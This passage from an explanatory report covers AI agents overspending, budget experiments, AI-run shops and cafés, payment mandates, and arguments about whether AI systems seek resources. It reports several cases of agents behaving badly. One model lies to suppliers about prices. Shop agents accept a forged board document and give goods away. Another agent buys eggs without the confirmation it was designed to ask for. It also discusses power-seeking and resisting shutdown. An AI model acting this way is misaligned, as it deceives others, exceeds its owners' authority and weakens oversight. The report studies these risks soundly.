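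A limit on each run can't replace the account cap, though, because 1,000 runs could spend $20,000 without any of them passing $20. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed coding project that used Claude, and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. That averages about $12,000 a day, roughly a hundredth of the accounting agent's rate, yet the total was 36 times as high. Thousands of runs that each looked normal could add up to $12,000 a day without any of them reaching the limit.

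Token limits would not have helped much with DN42 either, because most of the money went on rented machines. An owner who lets an agent rent machines needs limits on those as well. InfoQ notes that Amazon records a machine's launch within minutes, while the cost can take up to 24 hours to appear. An alert based on launches could therefore have reached the owner most of a day before the charge to their card.

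Tobias Schmidt, a consultant quoted by InfoQ, goes further and recommends blocking expensive machine types in any account an agent uses. He argues that restricting an agent to small machines limits the damage it can do. This limits the cost of each machine, but the DN42 agent also kept making duplicates, and enough small machines can produce a large bill. The owner would also have needed to limit the number of machines.

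InfoQ suggests giving each agent a separate account, so that rules for the agent don't get in the way of other work, and allowing only the models that an application needs. A three-person agency had planned to spend less than $100 on a chatbot with a cheap model, but its access key also worked for every other model Amazon offered. Thieves stole the key and ran up $14,000 in a day.

Narrow permissions can delay work, because an agent that really needs a large machine has to stop and ask its owner, who might be asleep. This would probably not have mattered for the DN42 job, since one small server could have done the whole scan if the members' estimate was right.

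## Experiments on whether AI agents can keep to a budget

An agent with good judgement about cost would rarely need a spending cap, because it would stop when a job was no longer worth finishing. To do this, it would need to know roughly how much more the job would cost. Experiments in 2026 suggest that language models estimate this badly, usually guessing too low.

Bai and colleagues asked the eight models in their study to estimate their token use before starting each software repair. The models could inspect the code first but not try to fix it. All eight tended to guess too low, and their guesses tracked actual use only loosely. The highest correlation was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Two older Claude models used more than twice as many tokens on the estimate as on the repair, while GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many on the estimate as on the repair.

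Experts' estimates of how long repairs would take didn't reliably predict token use either. Of the repairs that they expected to take a developer under 15 minutes, about 7% used more tokens than the average repair rated at over an hour. Part of the difficulty is that the same model can use few or many tokens on the same task. Success rose only slightly from the cheapest of a model's four runs to the second cheapest, then levelled off, and the expensive runs involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files.

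### Estimates at every turn

An agent might estimate better once it has seen how the work is going. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by first letting each agent work without enforcing a budget. The researchers then replayed the run to the same model and, after each turn, asked for a low and a high estimate of how much more it would need to finish. The model could instead answer that it could no longer finish within the budget. Because the run was already over, the researchers knew the right answer, and they could count the tokens used for estimating separately from those used for the task.

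They used four settings:

| Setting | Task | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push two boxes to their targets on a small grid | 2,500 tokens |
| Search-R1 | Answer questions that need several searches | 3,500 tokens |
| SWE-bench | Fix reported faults in real software | 160 turns |
| Warehouse | Manage a simulated firm's stock and cash for 24 weeks | Money, time and storage space |

The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, underestimates outnumbered overestimates. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions became sharply pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget was left to save.

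Models that were good at a task weren't reliably good at estimating its cost. In Search-R1, Opus succeeded most often, at 76%, but its estimated range contained the true cost only 23% of the time, compared with 37% for Sonnet, which succeeded slightly less often. The correlation between success rate and estimation accuracy was about 0.35. Warehouse has no success rate, so the correlation is based on at most 15 combinations of model and task, too few to measure it precisely.

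Newer models have since overtaken all five and may estimate better, given that the weaker models in each setting were more optimistic. Training on Sokoban raised a small model's accuracy at predicting whether it would finish from about 26% to 90%. Its cost estimates improved less, and the ranges it gave contained the true cost at most 47% of the time, up from about 11%. In further tests, models trained on one task lost most of their improvement on another.

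### Stopping when the agent gives up

Even late and unreliable warnings could save money. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if a program had stopped each run when the agent first reported that it could not be completed. Depending on the model, this would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, but also lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

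These savings seem too large for warnings that come mostly in the last fifth of a run. They are probably this large because a single warning ends the run. If a quarter of the predictions at some stage are "impossible", a program that stops a run at any such prediction will end many runs early, even though most predictions are still optimistic.

GPT-5.2 saved the most, at 64% of the tokens on failed runs, but it also gave up wrongly most often, at 6.6% of the checks on runs that later succeeded. Opus saved the least, at 28%, and gave up wrongly at only 2.2% of the checks. Bigger savings didn't always mean more mistakes, since Gemini saved more than Qwen (56% versus 39%) but gave up wrongly less often (2.8% versus 4.9%).

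Whether early stopping is worthwhile depends on the value of a finished task. Suppose 60 of 100 runs succeed and the 40 failures cost $2 each. If stopping early halves the cost of the failures, it saves $40. If it also ends three runs that would have succeeded, the owner saves about $13 for each finished task lost. That is worthwhile if a finished task is worth $5, but not if it is worth $50.

The published savings also leave out the cost of asking the agent for estimates. An agent that has to estimate its remaining cost after every turn reads its record about twice as often, which could use up much of the saving on a long run. Asking every fifth or tenth turn would cost less but catch failures later. A real agent might also change its behaviour after predicting failure, which a replayed recording can't show.

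### Telling an agent about its cap

If agents can't work out what a task will cost, an owner might still tell them how much they can spend. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, tested whether this helps by separating enforcing a cap from telling the agent about it, which usually go together. They did 5,835 runs, including those they used to choose the caps.

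Each task was to repair a short faulty program. The agent submitted a complete new version, learned how many hidden tests it had passed, and could try again up to ten times. In the main experiment, the agent attempted 136 tasks four times under each of five conditions. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for roughly two submissions.

| Condition | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
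| No cap, no added sentence | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| No cap, but a sentence stating a budget | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Cap, no added sentence | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Cap and a neutral sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Cap and a sentence stating the budget | 57.9% | 1,053 |

With the cap in force, success rose from 53.5% to 57.9% when the researchers told the agent its budget. Because any extra sentence can change how a language model responds, they gave another group of runs a neutral sentence of similar length, which described the task as one of a batch of automated repair tests. Success in that group was even higher, at 60.7%, so the information about the budget can't explain the improvement.

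The success rate was 2.8 percentage points lower when the budget was disclosed than with the neutral sentence. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −6.2 to +0.7 points, which includes no effect but leaves little room for a benefit. Under a tighter cap, the rate was 4.2 points lower, and the interval just excluded zero. This is weak evidence of harm because the researchers made several comparisons without adjusting for the added chance of a false positive. In smaller tests, neither different wordings nor a countdown of remaining tokens after each attempt helped.

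Enforcing the cap had a much larger effect, cutting success by 20 points and tokens per solved task by a factor of nearly 12. Most of that saving came from runs that would have failed anyway. Without the cap, about 144 of the 544 runs failed, and 136 runs reached a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens. Those 136 runs probably used more than four-fifths of all the tokens.

But the cap also stopped runs that would have succeeded. It saved an average of 9,458 tokens per run and cost 0.2 solved tasks per run:

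9,458 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 47,000 tokens saved for each solved task lost

At an assumed $3 per million tokens, that is about 14 cents. Anyone who values a working repair at more than 14 cents would have been better off without the cap, even though the cap cut tokens per solved task by a factor of twelve.

The experiment covers a narrow range of conditions. The researchers used two small open models, and the weaker one solved only 11% of its tasks without a cap and none with a cap. The programs were short and the caps very tight. The researchers also tried only one neutral sentence in the main experiment, and its mention of automated tests may itself have affected the model.

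### Where showing the budget helped

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a large benefit on longer tasks from their tracker, which shows an agent how many tool calls it has used and how many remain. They tested it with a Gemini 3 Flash model on 500 software repairs from SWE-bench. With a limit of 50 calls per repair, the tracker raised the share solved from 36.8% to 55.4%. The agent made about 46 calls on average with or without the tracker, and the cost hardly changed.

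Several differences could explain why disclosure helped here. One is that an agent with 50 calls can plan how to use them, such as how long to search for the fault before starting to fix it, while an agent limited to two attempts has almost no choices to make.

Tool calls are also easier to count than tokens. An agent can see that it has made 43 calls, but it can't easily tell how many tokens its next reply will use. Nabi and colleagues suggest that disclosure may work better for countable budgets.

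The experiments also differ in whether the agent has submitted anything by the time its budget runs out. In the experiment with short programs, the agent submitted a complete answer at every attempt, so a warning couldn't help by prompting it to submit. An agent repairing a large project may spend dozens of calls reading and testing code before it submits anything. The average was 46 calls and the limit was 50, so many of the uninformed agents were probably cut off before they finished. This would explain how the tracker raised success without more calls, and why the benefit shrank to 7 points when the limit was 70.

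But besides displaying a number, the tracker gave the agent advice at the start for each level of remaining budget, such as searching broadly while more than 70% was left and checking a single critical fact when less than 30% was left. The comparison had no neutral text, so some of the gain may have come from the advice, or simply from adding words. A neutral sentence added 7.2 points in the other experiment, though with a different model and different tasks. Separating these effects would take a placebo-controlled test on long tasks, and Nabi and colleagues have published the materials for one.

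Agents can overspend even when they know their budget. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a stated budget and a price list, on which a local search cost 18 units and a deep research tool cost 260. On questions that cheap searches could answer, a Claude Sonnet model exceeded the budget 74% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99% of the time.

GPT-5.4 spent much less, but often because it gave up or answered early. On 115 questions that needed the deep research tool, it sensibly never used the tool when the budget was too small to cover it. But it used the tool only once when the budget was large enough, and only three times when the budget was even larger. Gemini used a larger budget to buy more deep research on questions that didn't need it. An owner who looked only at total spending would have thought GPT-5.4 was good at managing money.

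Training may make budget information more useful. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained two small models that had struggled to finish tasks within budget, even with the total and remaining budget shown at every turn. Penalising overspending during training substantially improved their success within budget, including with budgets not used in training. Each trained version handled only one kind of budget, such as tokens or steps.

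The results depended on how training penalized overspending. Under one scheme, a run within budget scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, while any run over budget scored −1, even if it solved the task. An agent therefore scored higher by giving up within budget than by finishing slightly over it. This scheme generally produced the agents that stayed within budget most reliably, but a gentler penalty that grew with the overspend more often produced the agents that solved the most tasks within budget. An owner who already has an enforced cap may prefer the gentler penalty, since the cap will stop any serious overspending.

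### Choosing the limit

A tight limit can waste more money than it saves, because an agent that stops just before finishing has already spent most of the cost. Liu and colleagues also ran the Gemini agent without the tracker at three different limits:

| Limit on tool calls | Repairs solved | Average cost per repair attempted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8% | 18.50 cents |
| 60 | 53.2% | 20.40 cents |
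| 70 | 63.0% | 21.59 cents |

Raising the limit from 50 to 60 calls added 1.90 cents per attempt and solved another 16.4% of the repairs, so each extra success cost about 12 cents. The average success at the limit of 50 had cost 50 cents, so the extra ten calls were also worth buying. At some point extra successes would become too expensive, but the owner would have to test higher limits to find out where.

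Anthropic's *Task budgets*, documentation for a feature that shows Claude models a countdown of tokens, advises customers to measure how many tokens a representative set of tasks uses, then start with a budget that would cover 99% of them. This is much safer than using the average, which would cut off many ordinary runs. If the budget is clearly too small, the model may refuse the task, do only part of it or stop early.

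The 99% rule works badly if the sample includes many hopeless runs. In the experiment with short programs, a quarter of the uncapped runs reached the safety limit, so a budget covering 99% of all runs would have been about 40,000 tokens, though most successful repairs needed far less. Setting the budget from successful runs alone would be a better starting point, but the owner would need a way to tell which runs succeeded.

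One limit may not suit every task, either. In the study by Bai and colleagues, the repair that used the most tokens averaged about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest, so a limit high enough for the first would hardly restrain the second. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) describes a cheap probe that predicts the cost of a new coding task, and finds that careful instructions can substantially reduce token use on some tasks. Even a rough prediction could help sort tasks into small, medium and large budgets.

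Anthropic calls its countdown "a soft hint, not a hard cap", because the model may go over to avoid stopping in the middle of an action. The countdown also includes each piece of text only once, though the owner pays every time the model rereads it. In the earlier example of 2,000 new tokens a round, the countdown would fall by only 200,000 over 100 rounds, while the model read about 10 million. Anthropic recommends adding an enforced limit on the length of each reply. That doesn't limit the number of replies, so the owner still needs a cap on the cost of the whole run.

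### Saving unfinished work

The harm from stopping too early depends on what the owner has left. Suppose an agent has to check 500 invoices and stops after 300. The owner has 300 finished checks if the agent saved each result as it went, but nothing if it was going to write everything up at the end.

*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes a system that saves partial results in this way. Each time the agent uses another tenth of its budget, the program running it reports the total used. When the budget is nearly exhausted, the program prompts the agent to finish with its best answer so far. If the agent doesn't respond in time on a text task, the program submits the latest output, even if an earlier one was better. Nabi and colleagues mention that SWE-agent, a program for repairing software, similarly submits the existing edits automatically when a run exceeds its budget.

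The final warning has to come while the agent still has enough money to finish. If writing up the results costs $1, a warning with 50 cents left comes too late. Agents that underestimate their remaining costs are also likely to start the write-up too late, so the program should set aside money for it rather than leave that decision to the agent.

Partial results aren't always useful. An unfinished software repair may be worse than none if somebody installs it, so the agent should save it separately, with a note of what it tried and which tests still fail. A person can then decide whether to pay for more. If a $10 job stops after spending $8, finishing from the saved work brings the total to about $10, while starting over brings it to $18.

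## AI agents that buy goods and services

An agent that buys goods can waste its owner's money without exceeding its budget. It may order more than the owner can use, pay more than it needs to, or let somebody talk it into a bad deal. A limit on total spending caps the loss but doesn't prevent bad purchases within that limit.

### Anthropic's office shop

For about a month in early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the experiment, which the company ran with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, received a starting balance (the published instructions leave the amount blank) and would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and exchange messages with customers. It ordered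 stock by emailing Andon Labs, which acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

The shop lost money, and its steepest loss came from metal cubes. One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others then wanted one too. The agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost, then bought a large batch to be sold for less than it had paid. The agent's instructions advised against ordering much more than 30 of any product but set no minimum price.

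Employees also talked the agent into handing out discount codes and giving some goods away, including a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic staff 25% off, although they made up nearly all of its customers. At that discount, the agent would lose 50 cents on an item it bought for $8 and listed at $10. When an employee questioned the policy, the agent announced it would end the codes, then brought them back within days. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

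Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. The agent also had poor tools for tracking costs, so we can't tell from the first phase whether its problems came from eagerness to please customers or from a lack of information.

In the second phase, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company switched the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and made the purchase price of every item visible in the stock records. The agent could now compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. The company also instructed it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

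Anthropic thought making the agent follow procedures was among the most effective changes. That is plausible, since a seller who looks up the cost first is less likely to sell below it. But the company made many changes at once, and its employees were also growing tired of pressing for discounts. Anthropic still did not let the agent pay suppliers directly, so that a person would check each purchase. The better results are therefore evidence about a supervised agent.

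Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the chief executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It was a poor independent check because it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

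Both agents were also ready to accept a contract whose cost had no fixed limit. An employee proposed fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions at 65 cents a pound, for January. If the market price turned out higher, the shop would pay the difference:

shop's loss = 400 × (January price − $0.65)

The shop would lose $60 if onions were 80 cents a pound, but $540 if they were $2, more than twice the contract's face value of $260. A control that recorded the contract as a $260 purchase would have understated the risk. The agents dropped the plan only after another employee pointed out that American law bans onion futures.

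Reporters at the Wall Street Journal put a version of the shop through a harder test in their newsroom. Their agent started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. The newspaper's account, as quoted on Hacker News, describes a fake document in which the company's board suspended the chief executive's power to approve decisions. The two agents discussed the document and accepted it, and everything in the machine became free. The approval rule failed because an agent could set it aside after reading a convincing message.

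### A simulated year of trading

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, where they can make these mistakes without spending real money on stock. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email and pays $2 a day for the site. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or switch the goods, and others deliver late or go out of business.

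GPT-6 Astra leads the published results with an average final balance of $15,515. *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by the research group Epoch AI, gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, around four times as much. Andon Labs did not get this estimate by having people run the machine for a year.

The fees for running a model can be large relative to the size of the business. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the cost of a simulated year at $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Sol finished the year with $14,428. An owner who chose Astra over Sol would pay another $706 in fees to gain $1,087.

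Spending too cautiously can also be expensive. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese technology report by 新智元, describes a test of running a vending machine in which Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available in November 2026, came only 12th. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. It also recognised the test, recalled details of the research paper behind it, and suspected that suppliers' closures and customers' complaints were part of the test. It might therefore do better or worse in a real shop.

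Some models got good prices by deceiving suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier it paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched the false price. Andon Labs counted a statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning showed it had invented the number. A spending limit would not catch this deception, because the purchase looks like a bargain. An owner would have to check what the agent wrote to suppliers as well as what it paid them.

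### A café and a shop with real money

In April 2026 Andon Labs put an agent nicknamed Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, in charge of a Stockholm café with a budget of more than $21,000. AP (2026) reported that less than $5,000 remained by May, although the café had made more than $5,700 in sales. Much of the money went on setting up the business, so the fall in the balance is a poor measure of how well the agent spent it.

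The agent's orders are better evidence. It bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for the tiny café. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted by Willison (2026), it also bought 120 eggs, although the kitchen had no stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until staff warned that they would probably explode. An Andon Labs employee told AP that the agent lost track of past orders once they dropped out of the limited amount of text it could read at a time. This would explain repeat orders better than it explains the eggs.

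The agent also paid too much for delivery. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that it placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, paying $106 in delivery fees. It also missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to use an expensive grocery service instead. A reviewer who saw only one of those ten orders might well have approved it. A list of pending orders would have been more useful than a lower spending limit, which might have blocked purchases of bread.

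By November the café was still losing money. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the agent's token costs equalled or exceeded the café's revenue. At ten sales a day and one napkin per sale, 6,000 napkins would last 600 days.

Luna, the agent at Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had $100,000 and a company credit card. The shop opened on 10 April 2026. Luna's early purchases included too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), and too many toilet seat covers, according to Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*.

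The store had $60,000 left after five months, and its revenue was far below the cost of running the agent, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). At $8,000 a month, that money would last until the following spring, but the lease runs for three years. The losses don't all come from bad buying, since a new shop run by a person might also lose money in its first months.

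Accounts differ on how much freedom the agent had. Andon Labs' co-founder told Fortune (2026) that the company's businesses have no human "decision-makers", while SFGate's reporter wrote that people still had to "rubber stamp" the agent's decisions. If the reporter is right, human approval didn't prevent the losses.

### Personal agents

Consumers can now give similar powers to their own agents. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. They compete with Meta's agent, Muse.

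A mistake by Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent that worked in a web browser, shows why it matters whether the model or the payment system enforces a confirmation rule. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and other charges, without asking him. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before placing an order, but relied on the model to recognise when to do so. If the payment system had required Fowler's approval, the order could not have gone through without it.

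### Payment permissions with built-in limits

Payment companies have begun to write limits into the permission a user gives an agent, so that a seller or payment processor can check them independently of the agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, first published in September 2025, does this with signed statements called mandates. If the user will be away, an "intent mandate" states in advance what the agent may buy, with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date. If the user is present, a "cart mandate" records the exact goods and price they approve.

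The user's signature is a code produced with a secret key. If anyone later changes the price limit, the signature no longer matches the statement, and the payment system can reject it. Someone with a fake board document could not change the signed permission, but could still persuade an agent to make a foolish purchase that the permission allows.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the same month, gives the seller a payment token instead of the buyer's card number. The token is restricted to one seller and one checkout, and has a maximum amount and an expiry time. Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Pay, both announced in April 2025, also replace the card number with payment tokens, which can be linked to a particular agent and to limits set by the cardholder.

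Suppose that a user lets an agent buy one pair of black running shoes, size 9, from a named shop by Friday, for no more than $120 in total. The result depends on what the permission records and what somebody checks:

| The agent tries to buy | Payment token with a $120 maximum | Signed permission that also describes the shoes |
|---|---|---|
| The right shoes for $125 | Blocked | Blocked |
| A second pair for $120 | Blocked if the token works only once | Blocked if the system has recorded the first purchase |
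| Boots for $120 | Allowed | Blocked if the seller or processor compares the order with the permission |

An agent's spending limit has to apply to the final total, including delivery. If the limit is $120, a $115 pair of shoes with $10 delivery exceeds it, and the agent can ask the user for another $5. This may be a nuisance for someone who would gladly have paid it, but the same check would stop a $1,250 order.

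A duplicate order is harder to prevent if the agent can get new tokens. If the shop's confirmation gets lost, the agent may conclude that the first purchase failed, request another token and buy the shoes again. Each purchase is within its token's limit, but the user pays $240. To prevent this, the system issuing the tokens needs to count them all against a single $120 limit. The agent can also send the same order number when it retries, so that the shop recognises the duplicate.

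A precise description helps prevent an agent from buying the wrong item only if a computer can compare it with the order. A product code is easy to match, while "comfortable shoes for work" leaves the agent to interpret what the user meant. A signed permission for the right product code doesn't show whether the user chose the wrong size, but it records what the user authorised, which may help to settle a dispute.

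### Approving every purchase

Asking the user before every purchase could catch mistakes such as buying the wrong shoes, but only if the user reads the request, and people often don't. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested when they installed it. A trader at Citigroup dismissed 711 warnings without scrolling through them, even though far more was at stake.

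The design and frequency of warnings may affect whether people heed them. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate, compared with 33% for Firefox users. One possible reason is that Firefox saved users' exceptions by default, so they saw fewer repeated warnings. The study did not involve purchases, and people probably take more care when a price is on the screen.

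Standing spending limits apply even when no one is watching, but an agent limited to $50 per purchase and $300 a month could still buy six useless $50 items. Requiring the user to approve each purchase might save that $300, but it would also interrupt them for every useful purchase.

Combining a spending limit with human approval makes more sense than using either alone. The agent could reorder familiar goods from known sellers within a monthly limit, and ask about new sellers, unusual quantities and anything the user can't return. The request should include the final price and recent orders of the same item. Someone told that the café already had 5,000 napkins would have had a good reason to refuse another 1,000, which they couldn't have seen from the price of the new order alone.

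### Who bears the loss

In the United States, an owner who gives an agent permission to buy will often bear the cost of its mistakes. State laws generally allow software to form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. For debit cards and bank transfers, the federal Regulation E limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised payments. But under its official commentary, a consumer who lets someone use their card is fully liable for that person's payments, even those that exceed the permission, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Regulators had relatives and colleagues in mind, so it is uncertain how this applies to an AI agent.

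Credit card holders owe at most $50 for unauthorised use under federal law, but they too face the question of whether they authorised the agent. A signed limit could help. If a processor let a $125 payment through on a $120 permission, the user would have clear evidence that it exceeded what they had agreed to, and a much stronger case than if they had only told the agent to "buy me some shoes".

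If the agent ordered running shoes and the shop sent the $120 boots, the shop is responsible. If the agent ordered the boots, the shop did nothing wrong, and an American buyer may have to rely on the shop's returns policy. In the European Union, consumers can cancel most online purchases for any reason within 14 days of delivery, although they may have to pay for the return.

Businesses have less protection, because many of these rules cover only consumers. A business may also have to honour what its own agent tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about a discounted fare. He had relied on the chatbot in good faith, whereas a customer who used a forged board document to get free goods would have a much weaker claim.

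## Whether overspending shows that a system seeks resources

The café's agent bought far more napkins than its customers could use, and Knight's router bought billions of dollars of shares that nobody wanted. Some AI researchers expect capable systems to acquire more than their owners intend, because money and computing power help with almost any goal. If they are right, some runaway spending could be an early sign of this tendency rather than a simple fault.

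### Why almost any goal might call for more resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, was a robot built only to play chess. It can't play if someone switches it off, so it resists. More energy, matter and time would help it play, so it tries to get them, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid taking them from others.

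The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a general version of the argument in 2012, which Thorstad (2026) quotes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Bostrom argued that some things would make success more likely for a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence because agents with different goals converge on the same means.

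*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a related theorem about simplified worlds. Each world has a finite number of states, and an ideal agent earns a fixed reward in each state. Suppose that the agent can either switch off for good or enter a building and settle in one of three rooms, and that it cares only about where it ends up. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes from best to worst. Switching off comes first in only 6 of them, so the agent would enter the building in the other 18. The agent needs no wish to survive for this to hold, because three of the four possible outcomes are inside the building.

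Money also keeps options open, since an agent with $100 left can buy anything that an agent with $10 can, and more. But the theorem makes the strong assumptions that the agent always chooses perfectly and can see the whole state of its world. It also defines "most" goals as most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, with each way counted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real agents rarely choose perfectly and that designers try to pick good rewards. They only conjecture that ideal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

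*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the result to imperfect systems, as long as changing a setting can redirect them towards many different outcomes. For a trained agent, that setting could be the reward used in training. The prediction then holds only to the extent that the agent pursues that reward.

### What the critics dispute

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values his time more. Similarly, an agent told to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by hoarding resources first.

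Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and works out which decisions those desires would favour. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, but he does find a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later. For an agent with a budget, acquiring resources and keeping choices open may often be the same thing, because money can be used in so many ways. But an agent with this bias should be careful with its money, whereas Milkie Way's program ran up its bill by processing the same web pages repeatedly, which gave it no new options.

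Thorstad adds that agents can have several goals at once. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

He also objects to drawing conclusions from the number of possible outcomes. Suppose a designer replaces the off state in the example above with four harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it counts different sheep. One of these states would then be the best outcome in four-sevenths of the rankings. Either ideal agents would choose to count sheep, in which case designers could easily keep them from doing harm, or counting states is a poor way to predict whether they would avoid being switched off.

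Much of Thorstad's argument concerns whether AI systems would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. An agent can run up a surprising cloud bill just by taking twice the computing it was allowed. Doubts that AI systems would seek to disempower humanity therefore don't rule out that they would seek more resources than they were given. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) concludes that the argument that they would pursue power contains some truth but may be of limited use for prediction.

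### Overspending without an aim

Runaway spending doesn't require an aim, because a loop without a working stop rule keeps spending whatever the program is for. Repeating two multiplications was enough to raise the price of a book about flies to $23.7 million. The largest loss among these cases came from code that could not plan and that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. A working stop rule would have prevented that loss without changing the program's purpose. In the trading and cloud cases, the missing stop rule fully explains the spending, so adding a desire for resources would explain nothing more.

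This is convincing for older software, but it doesn't show that AI agents will fail only in the same ways. Trading firms also gave their programs far more money than most owners have given AI agents, so the sizes of the losses are weak evidence of which kind of system is more dangerous.

A middle view is that accidental overspending shows how much harm a system that did seek resources could do with the same open permissions. The DN42 agent rented machines for a job it had been given, but nothing would have stopped it from renting them for another purpose. Its owner had good reason to restrict its access to the Amazon account whether or not the agent was seeking resources.

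A spending limit that stops a faulty program might not stop a system that looks for ways around it. A program stuck in a loop won't open a second account when the first reaches its cap.

### Three explanations and a test

Overspending can come from a broken stop rule, from misjudging what something costs or how much is needed, or from seeking resources as a means to some goal. "Seeking" here means that the system chooses actions because they bring in resources, whether or not it has anything like a feeling of wanting them. The explanations predict different behaviour:

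| Explanation | After the task is done | When the price rises | When a limit blocks spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken stop rule | Spending continues | Nothing changes | The program halts or repeats the same attempt |
| Misjudged cost | Spending stops | The agent buys less once it understands the price | The agent stops, does less or asks for more |
| Resources sought as a means | Spending may continue if the resources could be useful later | The agent looks for a cheaper source | The agent looks for another way to get them |

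A system's response to a spending limit is more informative than its response to a higher price or to finishing its task. A careful shopper and a resource-seeker would both react to a higher price, and an agent that wants computing only for its current task may stop when the task is done. But repeated attempts to get past a limit are not enough to show resource-seeking, since a retry loop also produces them. The agent would have to change its method, and even then it might have mistaken the limit for a fault it was supposed to repair.

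Knight's router kept sending orders after it had filled its customers' orders, which points to a broken stop rule. The accounting agent's 15,000 retries point to the same problem. The café's napkins look like a misjudgement of how much it needed, as do the DN42 agent's oversized machines, but that agent's duplicates look more like a broken stop rule.

Most of these cases had no working limit, so they don't show how the software would have responded to one. The evidence therefore can't rule out that AI agents seek resources, though every case can be explained without it. At Goldman Sachs and Citigroup, where blocks did take effect, people rather than the software overrode them.

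### An agent that tried to extend its time limit

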